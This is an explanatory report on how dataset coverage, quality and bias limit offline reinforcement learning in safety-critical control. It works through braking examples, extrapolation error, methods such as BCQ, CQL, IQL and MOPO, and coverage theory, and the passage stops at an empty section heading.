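# How Dataset Quality and Bias Limit Offline Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Tasks

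## Learning to act from a fixed record of past decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for tasks in which each decision affects the next, such as driving a car, treating a patient or running a chemical reactor. A program receives a numerical reward after each decision and looks for a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time. It usually finds this rule by trial and error, acting, observing the result and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must instead learn its rule entirely from a fixed dataset of decisions that people or other machines have already made, along with their outcomes. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) avoids that name because "batch" has other meanings in machine learning.

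Offline reinforcement learning is most appealing for tasks where trial and error is dangerous. Faults in the dataset also do the most harm in these tasks, because the program never gets the new experience that would correct them.

### One line of a driving log

Take a controller that has to brake a car as it comes up behind a slower one. The *state* is the situation as the data describes it: the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead, how fast the gap is closing, and whether the road is wet. The *action* is the choice made in that state, here a brake setting from 0 (coasting) to 1 (full braking), chosen once a second. For the *reward*, suppose that engineers subtract the brake setting each second, since braking is uncomfortable, and subtract 100 for a collision. One line of the log then looks like this:

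| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Episode over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 m/s, gap 31 m, closing at 6 m/s, wet | brake at 0.3 | −0.3 | 22 m/s, gap 26 m, closing at 4 m/s, wet | no |

A dataset is a large collection of such lines, though in real datasets each line holds more numbers. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses states of about 80 measurements and actions of 22 numbers, a fan speed and a valve opening for each of 11 cooling units. Real logs also tend to lack the reward column. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021), who built the *NeoRL* test datasets to resemble industrial ones, point out that engineers have to calculate rewards afterwards from goals they have written down. A poor reward formula therefore affects every line of the dataset.

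A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. The *behaviour policy* is whoever or whatever made the recorded decisions, in this case the drivers. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the driver holds the brake at 0.3 for three seconds, just enough to match the speed of the car ahead, the return is −0.3 − 0.27 − 0.243, or about −0.81.

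The *Q-value*, written $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the return expected after taking action *a* in state *s* and following policy π from then on. The same action can therefore have different Q-values under different policies. In the state above, coasting for one second brings no immediate penalty. If the policy then brakes at 0.3 for three seconds, the Q-value of coasting is −0.73. If the policy keeps coasting, the car hits the one ahead in the sixth second, and the Q-value is about −59.

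With these numbers, each second of delay makes the discounted penalty for braking a tenth smaller, as long as enough gap remains. The controller with the highest return therefore brakes late, in states close to a crash. Careful drivers avoid these states, so their log contains few of them. Engineers can add a penalty for short gaps, but some incentive to approach dangerous states remains wherever caution lowers the return, as it does in a data centre that pays for every degree of cooling.

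### Trial, copying and offline learning

A program that learns by trial can correct a wrong estimate by acting on it. If its Q-value for coasting is too high, it coasts, crashes and lowers the estimate. An offline program cannot try the action, so the error remains. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the driver had coasted instead. To improve on the recorded drivers, a policy must do something they did not do, and the data may contain little or no evidence about that choice. The error in a Q-value estimated for an action missing from the data is called extrapolation error.

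*Behaviour cloning* avoids these questions. It uses supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the recorded state and ignores the rewards, so a cloned controller copies the drivers' braking, including their faults. It also does poorly in unfamiliar states. A small error leaves the car closer to the vehicle ahead than the drivers would have been, which makes another error more likely. Levine and colleagues restate a theorem for the most favourable case, in which every recorded action is the best one. If the controller errs with probability ε in states like the recorded ones, the best bound on its expected number of mistakes over *H* steps grows as *H*²ε. The bound grows only as *H*ε if the controller can drive during training and an expert then labels the right action in the states it reached. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are 10 mistakes and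 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

Offline reinforcement learning also uses the rewards, so it can in principle outperform every driver in the log. If one driver brakes early in the rain and another releases the brake smoothly at the end, a policy can learn to do both. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) proves that offline reinforcement learning has no advantage over behavioral cloning when the records come from a flawless expert and the task has no helpful structure, because both methods can only guess in states the expert never visited. Offline reinforcement learning has better guarantees when the recorded decisions are noisy and the task is long, or when only a few states require exactly the expert's action. Driving plausibly has few such states, since small differences in pedal pressure don't matter for most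 of a journey.

Hospitals, vehicle makers and plant operators already hold such records, and learning by trial and error in their settings can kill people. Levine and colleagues think that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and that a partly trained one is out of the question. Steier (2026) observes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that a clinical trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) rules out partly trained agents on real chemical plants because of safety and cost. Agents can be trained in simulators instead, but the same paper favors historical plant data because simulators have trouble reproducing how a chemical process really behaves.

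The approach has worked well on live equipment at least once. Zhan and colleagues trained a controller on a data centre's historical logs and ran it in the production facility for a total of 2,000 hours. It cut the energy used for cooling by 14 to 21 per cent and broke no safety or operating limit. The logs were too few and too narrow for standard methods, so the team built physical knowledge into the model, including which cooling units affect which sensors.

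### Coverage and quality

*Coverage* is the extent to which the dataset contains the states a policy would meet and the actions it would choose. A state or action that is missing from the dataset or very rare in it is *out-of-distribution*. *Dataset quality* is how good the recorded decisions were, usually measured by their average return. *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counts breadth of exploration as part of quality, but this report separates the two because a dataset can have broad coverage and low quality, or the reverse.

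Suppose every episode has one decision. The gap is long or short, and the driver coasts, brakes gently or brakes hard. A careful driver and a driver who picks actions at random on a test track each leave six entries.

| Situation and action | Return | Careful driver's entries | Random driver's entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long gap, coast | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Long gap, brake gently | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Long gap, brake hard | −3 | 0 | 1 |
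| Short gap, coast | −100 | 0 | 1 |
| Short gap, brake gently | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Short gap, brake hard | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Combinations covered** | | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| **Average return** | | −0.5 | −18 |

The careful driver's dataset has high quality and low coverage. Cloning it gives a good controller. But a program that tries to improve on it has no entry for coasting at a short gap, and if it assumes the return of 0 from the long-gap entries also applies there, it will rank coasting above braking. The random driver's dataset records very poor driving, but a program can find the best action in both situations by comparing its entries, although collecting them involved a collision.

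*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures coverage by counting the distinct state-action pairs in a dataset and dividing by the count in a reference dataset of the same size. With the random driver's entries as the reference, the careful driver scores 2/6, or 0.33. The paper measures quality by the average return, rescaled so that different tasks are comparable. The coverage count is easy to understand, but it gives every pair the same weight, so a log could score high with a million distinct entries of motorway driving and none of a child stepping into the road.

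Coverage in the fuller sense depends on the policy. A controller that does what the drivers did needs little data beyond their log, but one that brakes later than they did needs examples that the log doesn't contain. Collecting data with random actions doesn't always solve this. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) notes that a random policy tries many actions, but only in the states that random behaviour can reach. A driver who picked pedals at random would leave the road long before reaching motorway speed. At the other extreme, a fixed rule always takes the same action in a given state, so its data can't show how different actions compare there.

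### Bias

*Dataset bias* is a systematic difference between what the data shows and what is true of the task. Collecting more data in the same way does not remove it.

- A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded factor that influenced both the decision and its outcome: drivers brake hard when they see a child near the kerb, the log has no column for children, and hard braking then turns up alongside accidents as if it caused them.
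- *Selective recording* keeps or drops events according to what happened in them, as when a device saves only the seconds around a violent stop.
- *Mislabelled or badly timed entries* attach the wrong action or outcome to a state; at 24 m/s, a brake signal logged half a second late is 12 metres out of place.
- *Under-represented groups or conditions*, such as snow or patients with an uncommon illness, contribute so few lines that the policy follows the pattern of the majority.

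Ordinary engineering produces much of this unintentionally. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes logs from communication networks in which the reward arrives late, because engineers measure service quality over a window of time, and the controller may have changed during collection.

The remedy depends on the fault. The right extra data fixes missing coverage. For example, staged stops on a wet test track would supply the lines that commuters do not. More data of the same kind does not remove bias. Ten times as many logs without a column for children would make the false link between braking and accidents look more certain. Under-representation resembles both problems. Winter recordings would correct it, but a longer log with the same share of snow would add some snow lines without reducing the majority's weight.

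### Why careful operators leave few records of danger

Braking is safety-critical, unlike recommending films, because the outcomes at stake are rare, severe and irreversible. Average return is a poor measure of performance when such outcomes are possible. For example, a policy that earns −2 on every trip has a worse average than one that earns −1 on 999 trips and −100 for a collision on the thousandth, which averages about −1.1. The first policy scores better only if the collision penalty exceeds 1,001. Some methods avoid this trade-off by counting safety violations as a separate *cost* and limiting the total cost per episode. Steier argues that nobody should use a policy learned from hospital records without a guarantee, at a stated level of confidence, that it improves on existing practice.

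The records seldom hold enough dangerous moments to support such a guarantee, mostly because operators do their jobs well. Suppose that one braking event in 10,000 is truly hazardous and that drivers respond to 99 per cent of hazards by braking promptly. A log of a million events then contains 100 hazards, and the driver did something other than brake promptly in only one of them. Any estimate of how the alternatives would turn out depends on that one case. Ten million events would supply about ten. These few cases are also likely to come from unusual circumstances, such as a distracted driver or a failing sensor, so they may be biased as well as scarce.

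Industrial plants seem to follow the same pattern. Qin and colleagues write, without giving measurements, that operators stick to actions handed down from one generation to the next because experimenting is costly and risky. Zhan and colleagues found narrow coverage in their data centre logs, which came from conventional controllers that staff tune conservatively to prevent overheating.

*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a simulated polymerisation reactor whose coolant temperature may range from 280 to 400 kelvin. In 100 recorded start-ups, the coolant stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 kelvin, less than 4 per cent of the permitted range, even though the controllers' settings were drawn at random. Varied controllers therefore do not guarantee varied actions. Because the data were so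 narrow, a learned controller that used its estimated returns without adjusting for uncertainty failed in 13 of 15 test start-ups. When the team subtracted three standard deviations of uncertainty from each estimate, a form of *pessimism*, none of 15 failed.

The rarity of violations also limits what a successful deployment can prove. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the data centre's 2,000 hours without a violation are still compatible with a true rate of one violation in about 670 hours. That rate may be acceptable for cooling servers, but it is far too high for a ventilator or a braking system.

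### What different kinds of evidence can show

*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) surveys proofs that, with certain kinds of data, some tasks need impractically large datasets whatever algorithm is used. But these proofs depend on assumptions, and a hospital can rarely check whether its records satisfy them.

In a simulator, researchers can change coverage while holding quality steady, or the reverse, and then run the finished policy and count its crashes without real harm. This convenience is much of the reason simulator experiments dominate. According to *D4RL* (2020), a collection of benchmark datasets, earlier successes on real systems relied on private equipment or expensive human labelling for evaluation, which other researchers could not easily reuse. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) reports that most results on a related problem, starting a trial-and-error learner from offline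 data, come only from simulated robot control. A simulator also records every variable that matters unless its designer hides one, so the usual experiments reveal little about confounding.

Hospital records show what happened to patients, including deaths, under the treatments that doctors chose. Any figure for a different treatment policy is an estimate from those same records, with the same gaps and biases. Clinical trials avoid this problem by applying recommendations to new patients and comparing the results with ordinary care. They can reveal a bias that no analysis of the old records would, but a trial of ordinary size may include too few cases of a rare harm to estimate how often it occurs. Driving and robot studies can test a policy in situations missing from the recordings it learned from, but only in situations that the testers thought to stage.

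## How a gap in the data becomes a wrong action

An offline program will overestimate the value of some untried actions. A policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate tends to choose these overestimated actions, and the usual training method then spreads the errors to states where the data is complete.

### The wet bend

Most methods in this field build on Q-learning. For each recorded line, with state *s*, action *a*, reward *r* and next state *s′*, the program moves its estimate towards a target:

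$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the move. The target, in square brackets, adds the reward to the discounted value of the best next action. The reward comes from the log, but the value of the next action is the program's own current estimate. Building one estimate on another is called *bootstrapping*. The maximum covers every possible action, recorded or not, and a neural network returns a number for each.

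Suppose a car approaches a wet bend, and the reward function also rewards progress, so good driving has a positive value. Every driver in the log braked there, and braking has a true Q-value of 10. Accelerating would send the car off the road and has a true Q-value of −100. The network estimates that value as 12, perhaps by generalizing from dry bends, and the log has no data to correct the estimate because no driver accelerated there.

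The update uses the maximum Q-value at the bend, which is 12. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no reward in the second before the bend, it assigns the preceding state a value of 0.99 × 12 = 11.88 instead of the correct 9.9. A minute before the bend, the estimate is still 1.1 too high, although the log may cover that stretch of road thoroughly. If a side road with a Q-value of 11 branches off just before the bend, a program with correct values takes it. A program with the inflated estimate compares 11.88 with 11, drives on to the bend and accelerates there, so its actual return from the junction is −99.

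Extra untried actions make this worse, even if the guesses are right on average. Suppose the network guesses the values of ten untried actions, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The largest of the ten errors is about 7.7 on average. If all ten actions were really worth 5, half as much as braking, the highest guess would still average 12.7, which is more than braking's 10. With a hundred such actions, the expected largest error is about 12.5. Real controllers often choose among far more. The data-centre controller described earlier sets 22 numbers at once, and just three settings for each would give about 31 billion combinations. Similar actions tend to share their errors, so these are not 31 billion independent guesses, but there are still many that could be too high.

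A program that learns by trial and error would correct the guess by acting on it. With a learning rate of 0.5, one crash at the bend would lower the estimate from 12 to −44. In the fixed dataset, no line records accelerating on the wet bend, so no update compares the guess with an outcome, however long training continues.

### Tracing the failure

Q-learning is an "off-policy" method, meaning that in principle it can learn from decisions made by anyone. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, tested whether its deep-learning descendants really could. They used DDPG, a standard algorithm in which one network estimates Q-values and another learns to choose actions that score highly, and a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. An offline DDPG learner trained on three kinds of data:

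- a million steps from a DDPG learner that added heavy random noise to its actions, which gave a diverse dataset;
- the experience of a second DDPG learner that trained at the same time on the same data, but also controlled the robot;
- a million steps from an expert, which was a fully trained DDPG policy.

The offline learner did much worse than the policy that collected the data in all three cases, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. In the shared-data experiment, it fell far behind in every trial, even though both learners used the same algorithm and data. On the expert data, it soon chose actions the expert never took. Fujimoto and colleagues attributed these failures to what they called extrapolation error. In two much smaller tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, DDPG learned from only 5,000 steps of random actions. Random behaviour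 covers most of what can happen in tasks that small, so this supports their diagnosis.

They attribute the error to three related causes. The relevant data may be missing, as on the wet bend. There may be too few examples to show how often each outcome follows an action. Or the data may be sufficient, but training gives most weight to situations that are common in the dataset, which may not be the ones the new policy leads to.

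Their smallest example needs no neural network. In state A, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and leads to state B. In state B, action 0 gives no reward and leads back to A. A log of this ideal behaviour has two lines, one for each action. A method that estimates values from the nearest recorded example of the same action gives each action the same value in both states. With a discount factor of 0.99, it values action 1 at about 50.3 and action 0 at about 49.7. It therefore chooses action 1 in state B as well, where that action gives no reward, so the learned policy is bad even though the log records only ideal behaviour.

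Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney repeated the shared-data experiment on 57 Atari games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An active learner played, and a passive learner received the same data in the same order. After 100 million steps, the two learners preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states on average. The passive learner strongly overestimated some values in about 12 of the games.

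They then gave the passive learner the active learner's targets, so that its own errors could no longer feed back into its training. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive learner still failed in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore seems to amplify the failure without being its root cause. On the wet bend, the network might still guess 12 for accelerating even if the program were given the correct 9.9 for the preceding state. The passive learner did better when the active learner took more random actions. Randomness in the game itself made little difference, presumably because it added no new actions to the data.

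In one test, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained network and kept training the copy on data generated by the frozen original. The copy started with the same good policy that generated its data, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. A good starting policy gives little protection if further training can change the estimated values of actions that rarely appear in the data.

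### Keeping to recorded actions

The most direct remedy is to leave unrecorded actions out of the maximum. Fujimoto and colleagues call this batch-constrained Q-learning. Its update for a dataset *D* is:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in D} Q(s',a')\right]$$

On the wet bend, braking is the only candidate, so the preceding state gets the correct value of 9.9. The method can still improve on the recorded drivers by combining the best parts of different journeys. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that it does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state if the same action in the same state always has the same result and the log continues from every state it reaches.

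Exact matching fails when actions are continuous, because a brake setting of 0.3127 may appear only once. The practical version, BCQ, trains a second network to generate actions like the recorded ones. For each state it draws *n* candidates, adjusts each by at most Φ and takes the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ is a form of behaviour cloning when it has one candidate and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when both are unlimited. When Fujimoto and colleagues increased Φ on expert data, performance dropped and the value estimates became less stable. BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data in all of their main tests, including one in which an expert acted at random 30 per cent of the time.

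Restricting the policy to recorded actions does not protect against lucky outcomes in the data. If a single driver had accelerated through the wet bend and happened to stay on the road, accelerating would count as a recorded action, with a high value based on that one entry.

### Lowering unsupported values

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep every action available but lower the estimates that the data does not support. Their method, CQL, is the best-known form of pessimism. It looks for the Q-values that minimise

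$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat{\pi}_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

The last term is ordinary Q-learning, which pulls each recorded estimate towards its target *y*. The first part is the penalty, and α sets its strength. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum (for values of 10 and 12 it is 12.13), so minimising it pushes down the highest estimates. The subtracted term is the average estimate for the recorded actions, weighted by their frequencies $\hat{\pi}_\beta$, and it pushes those estimates back up.

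On the wet bend, the penalty pushes accelerating down with a force of α*p* and braking up with the same force, where

$$p = \frac{e^{Q(\text{accelerate})}}{e^{Q(\text{brake})}+e^{Q(\text{accelerate})}}$$

At the start *p* is 0.88. Take α = 4 and a step size of 0.5, treat the two estimates as separate entries in a table, and hold the target for braking at 10. The estimates then change as follows:

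| Stage of training | Braking | Accelerating | Value taught to the preceding state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.00 | 12.00 | 11.88 |
| After one update | 11.76 | 10.24 | 11.64 |
| After three updates | 11.03 | 9.47 | 10.92 |
| Within a hundred updates | 10.03 | about 5 | 9.93 |

The controller chooses braking after a single update. The value passed back to the preceding state takes longer to recover, because the penalty first pushes the estimated value of braking above its target. As the estimate for accelerating falls, *p* shrinks, the upward push on braking weakens, and the braking estimate returns to its target.

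CQL ranks accelerating below braking only because no recorded driver tried it, not because it has learned that accelerating is worth −100. It would rank them the same way if accelerating were the best choice. This caution helps when the missing action is dangerous, but does harm when the missing action would prevent an accident, such as swerving around an obstacle when every recorded driver braked.

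In a real network the estimates are linked, so the penalty can also lower the values of good actions that resemble bad ones. On three Hopper datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that CQL's predictions were between 7 and 43 points below the returns its policies earned. A common alternative is to train several Q-networks and use the lowest estimate. With 20 networks, this still overestimated the returns by between about 2,500 and 885,000 points. Kumar and colleagues also prove that CQL's estimates err on the low side, but their proofs assume that every action has some chance of appearing in each recorded state, which is untrue of the wet bend.

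### Learning values without guessing

BCQ and CQL still ask the Q-network about actions that may not be in the data. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid doing so while they learn values. Their method, IQL, learns a separate value *V*(*s*) for each state, which approximates the value of the best recorded action there. It minimises two losses:

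$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\Big], \qquad u = Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when *u* is negative and 0 otherwise. If τ is 0.9, recorded actions that are better than *V* have nine times the weight of those that are worse, which pulls *V* towards the best of them. Suppose half the drivers at another bend braked gently, with a value of 10, and half braked hard, with a value of 6. An ordinary average would be 8, but *V* is 9.6 with τ = 0.9 and 9.96 with τ = 0.99. It can approach 10 but never exceed it. On the wet bend, *V* is 10 and the preceding state gets 9.9, because braking is the only recorded action and the calculation doesn't use the guess of 12.

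IQL produces a policy by copying the recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$, where β controls how strongly the weighting favours better actions. With β = 1, gentle braking at the second bend has about 55 times the weight of hard braking.

This last step matters more than its position suggests. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) combined several ways of learning values with several ways of turning them into a policy. One alternative to weighted copying trains the policy directly towards high Q-values, with an added term that keeps it near the recorded actions. It matched or outperformed weighted copying in 15 of 16 settings. But it relies on Q-value estimates for the policy's own actions, which may not appear in the data, so it brings back some of the extrapolation that IQL removed.

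Some extrapolation is harmless. If the log contains brake settings of 0.30 and 0.32, a program can safely estimate that 0.31 would have a similar effect. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DMG, a 2024 method that builds on this by mixing the values of recorded actions with those of actions slightly beyond the data in its targets. This limits overestimation without giving up generalisation altogether. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead favours actions with less uncertain estimates when choosing actions for its targets. Both approaches need some way to tell a small step beyond the data from a large one, and in some tasks even a small difference can be dangerous, as when an extra 2 per cent of throttle that may be harmless on a dry road is enough to lose grip on a wet one.

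### Penalising an uncertain model

Another family of methods first learns a model that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. The policy then practises inside the model, as if in a simulator. This produces experience of unrecorded actions, but it is imaginary experience, and a policy can exploit errors in the model just as it exploits errors in Q-values. *MOPO* (2020) therefore subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

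$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the predicted reward, *u* is an estimate of the model's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers often train several models on the same data and base *u* on the spread of their predictions.

Suppose the models predict a return of 12 for accelerating on the wet bend, with an uncertainty of 3 in that step and none for braking. With λ = 1, the penalised value is 9, and the policy brakes. With λ = 0.5, it is 10.5, and the policy accelerates. Choosing λ safely would require knowing how wrong the models are, which nobody can work out from the data. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that nobody can calculate a model's true error without knowing how the real system behaves. The spread between the models' predictions is used as a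 substitute. If all the models learned about grip from dry roads, they may all predict that the car will hold the wet bend, which would make the penalty close to zero.

Results with this approach are mixed. It worked in the simulated chemical reactor described earlier, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a version of MOPO to real robots. But *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) observes that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the dataset contains it. Because the same λ applies everywhere, the penalty can be too weak to exclude a dangerous action yet strong enough to exclude useful ones.

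### Unfamiliar states

In the wet bend example, the log includes the state but not the action the policy chooses. It contains at least one acceptable action for that state, and all of these remedies are meant to keep the policy close to it. But if no recorded driver ever slid sideways, a car that is already sliding is in a state the log doesn't cover, so there is no acceptable recorded action to fall back on.

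Kumar and colleagues note that this problem does not affect training, because the Q-learning update uses only states from the dataset. It appears when the policy is deployed. CQL's penalty applies to recorded states, so it does not directly constrain values during a slide. BCQ's generator has no examples of typical actions in a slide, and IQL has no actions there to copy. All three will still output a steering angle, with no indication that it is a guess. A penalised model can do somewhat better, because its simulated journeys may include slides and the penalty can teach the policy to avoid them. It offers little help with steering once the car is sliding, because all its predictions there are unreliable.

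A car can reach such states without choosing a single unusual action. A gust of wind may be enough, and so may a series of small errors. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the harm from small copying errors can grow with the square of the length of the episode, which is the bound quoted in the previous section for behaviour cloning. The argument is short:

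1. A controller copies an expert for *H* steps. In the states the expert visits, it picks a wrong action with probability ε.
2. Until its first mistake, the controller stays in the expert's states, so the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε.
3. After that mistake it may be in a state the expert never visited. In the worst case, it does everything wrong from then on. A first mistake at step *t* therefore costs up to *H* − *t* + 1 mistakes.
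4. Adding up over all the steps gives an expected total of at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}$$

For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, this is about 5 mistakes. For 200 steps it is about 20, so doubling the length of the journey roughly quadruples the number of mistakes. The general bound, *H*²ε, is about twice as large because ε may be only an average over the journey. All of the risk could then fall on the first step, where a mistake has probability *H*ε and can spoil all *H* steps.

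This is a worst case, and on many roads a small steering error corrects itself. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound that depends on how well an expert could recover from a mistake. If an expert who took over after any single mistake could limit the extra cost to *u*, and the controller has an error rate of ε in the states it reaches itself, the total extra cost is at most *uH*ε. When the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the harm grows only in proportion to the length of the journey. When the mistake is a crash, recovery is impossible, *u* may be as large as *H*, and the bound is *H*²ε again. Achieving a low error rate in the controller's own states usually takes an expert who corrects the controller as it drives. That low error rate therefore gives the least extra assurance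 in tasks where mistakes are irreversible.

Offline reinforcement learning has the same difficulty and adds to it by deliberately departing from the recorded decisions. Park and colleagues found that current algorithms often choose well in states like those in the training data, but that errors in new states limit their performance. Broad data helped, even when the recorded decisions were mediocre, and so did adjusting the policy during use according to its Q-values. In an unfamiliar state, however, those Q-values are also extrapolations. They proved useful in simulators, where a run can be restarted after a wrong action.

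A different approach is to steer the agent back towards familiar states. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes SCAS, a 2024 method that does this with a learned model and also suppresses unfamiliar actions. For a sliding car, this means relying on a model trained on a log with no examples of sliding.

Some copying errors would remain no matter how much the expert drove. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study learners that cannot reproduce the expert everywhere, for instance because a robot's sensors miss something a human can see. Such a learner has to make mistakes somewhere, and they argue that it needs to interact with the environment to find out which ones are harmful. It can't learn this from a fixed log of expert driving, which shows only what happened when the expert got things right.

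## What theory proves about coverage

Pessimistic methods stay close to decisions that the data supports, so they work only if the data supports good decisions. Theorists have calculated how much data is enough when a task has a modest number of states. For larger tasks, they have proved that a dataset can be far too small even when its coverage seems generous.

### The concentrability coefficient

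The standard measure of coverage in this theory is the *concentrability coefficient*. It is the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data contains it:

$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here μ(*s*,*a*) is the probability that a dataset entry has state *s* and action *a*, and $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the share of time policy π spends on that pair. If later rewards are discounted, later visits also count for less in $d^{\pi}$.

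Suppose a driver faces a clear road, a slower car or a stopped car, and either coasts or brakes. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the action doesn't affect which of these states comes next. Engineers recorded the driving log at quiet hours, when stopped cars are rare, but want a policy for all hours.

| State and action | Share of log | Good policy's share | Ratio | Late braker's share | Ratio |
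|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, coast | 0.640 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Clear road, brake | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower car, coast | 0.019 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 10 |
| Slower car, brake | 0.180 | 0.19 | 1.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopped car, coast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | infinite |
| Stopped car, brake | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The good policy has a coefficient of 10. The coefficient is the worst ratio, not the average, so stopped cars determine it even though they take up only 1 per cent of the policy's time. The late braker's coefficient is infinite because nobody in the log coasted towards a stopped car. The lowest possible coefficient is 1, which means the data matches the policy's own behaviour exactly.

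### One good policy or all policies

*All-policy coverage* requires a finite coefficient for every possible policy, including reckless ones. The log above doesn't meet this requirement. A test-track log with equal numbers of all six pairs would, with no coefficient above 6, but someone would have to coast towards stopped cars to produce it. Che points out that this approach scales badly because the coefficient for evenly spread data grows with the number of states. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, it can reach 10,000.

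*Single-policy coverage* requires a finite coefficient for only one good policy, and the quiet-hours log meets this requirement. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows why this is not enough for a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward in the log. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while ten others each give 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. The log contains the first action a thousand times and each of the others once. There is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of the ten gave 1 in the log. The learner then picks such an action, although its true average reward is only 0.25. A larger log does not necessarily help. For any size from 500 samples upwards, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a problem in which the best action makes up more than 90 per cent of the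 data and the learner's reward still falls almost 0.3 short of the best action's on average.

A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty that shrinks as an action's sample count grows. With their formula and a 5 per cent allowance for error, the penalty is about 1.74 for an action tried once and 0.06 for one tried a thousand times. The lucky action scores −0.74 and the reliable one 0.44. Write $\hat r$ for an estimated reward, *r* for the true one, *b* for the penalty, $\hat a$ for the learner's choice and $a^*$ for the good action. Then

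$$r(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(a^*)-b(a^*)\;\ge\;r(a^*)-2\,b(a^*)$$

The outer inequalities hold because the penalties are large enough to cover the estimation errors. The middle one holds because the learner chose the action with the highest penalised estimate. The loss is therefore at most twice the good action's penalty, however little data there is on the other actions. In a task with many steps, the same reasoning limits the loss to about twice the total penalty along the good policy's path.

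The learner does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well, even if that policy is not optimal. But if every recorded driver brakes late, the theorem does not guarantee that the learner will match a driver who brakes early.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that copying can fail even when the coefficient is close to 1, where it might seem the safer choice. In tasks with one decision per episode and a coefficient of 1.2, copying the most common action in each state can lose at least 0.2 out of a maximum reward of 1, even with unlimited data, because the surplus lines can put the wrong action in the majority in a fifth of the states. In the same tasks, the pessimistic learner's loss shrinks to zero as the data grows.

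### How many samples are enough

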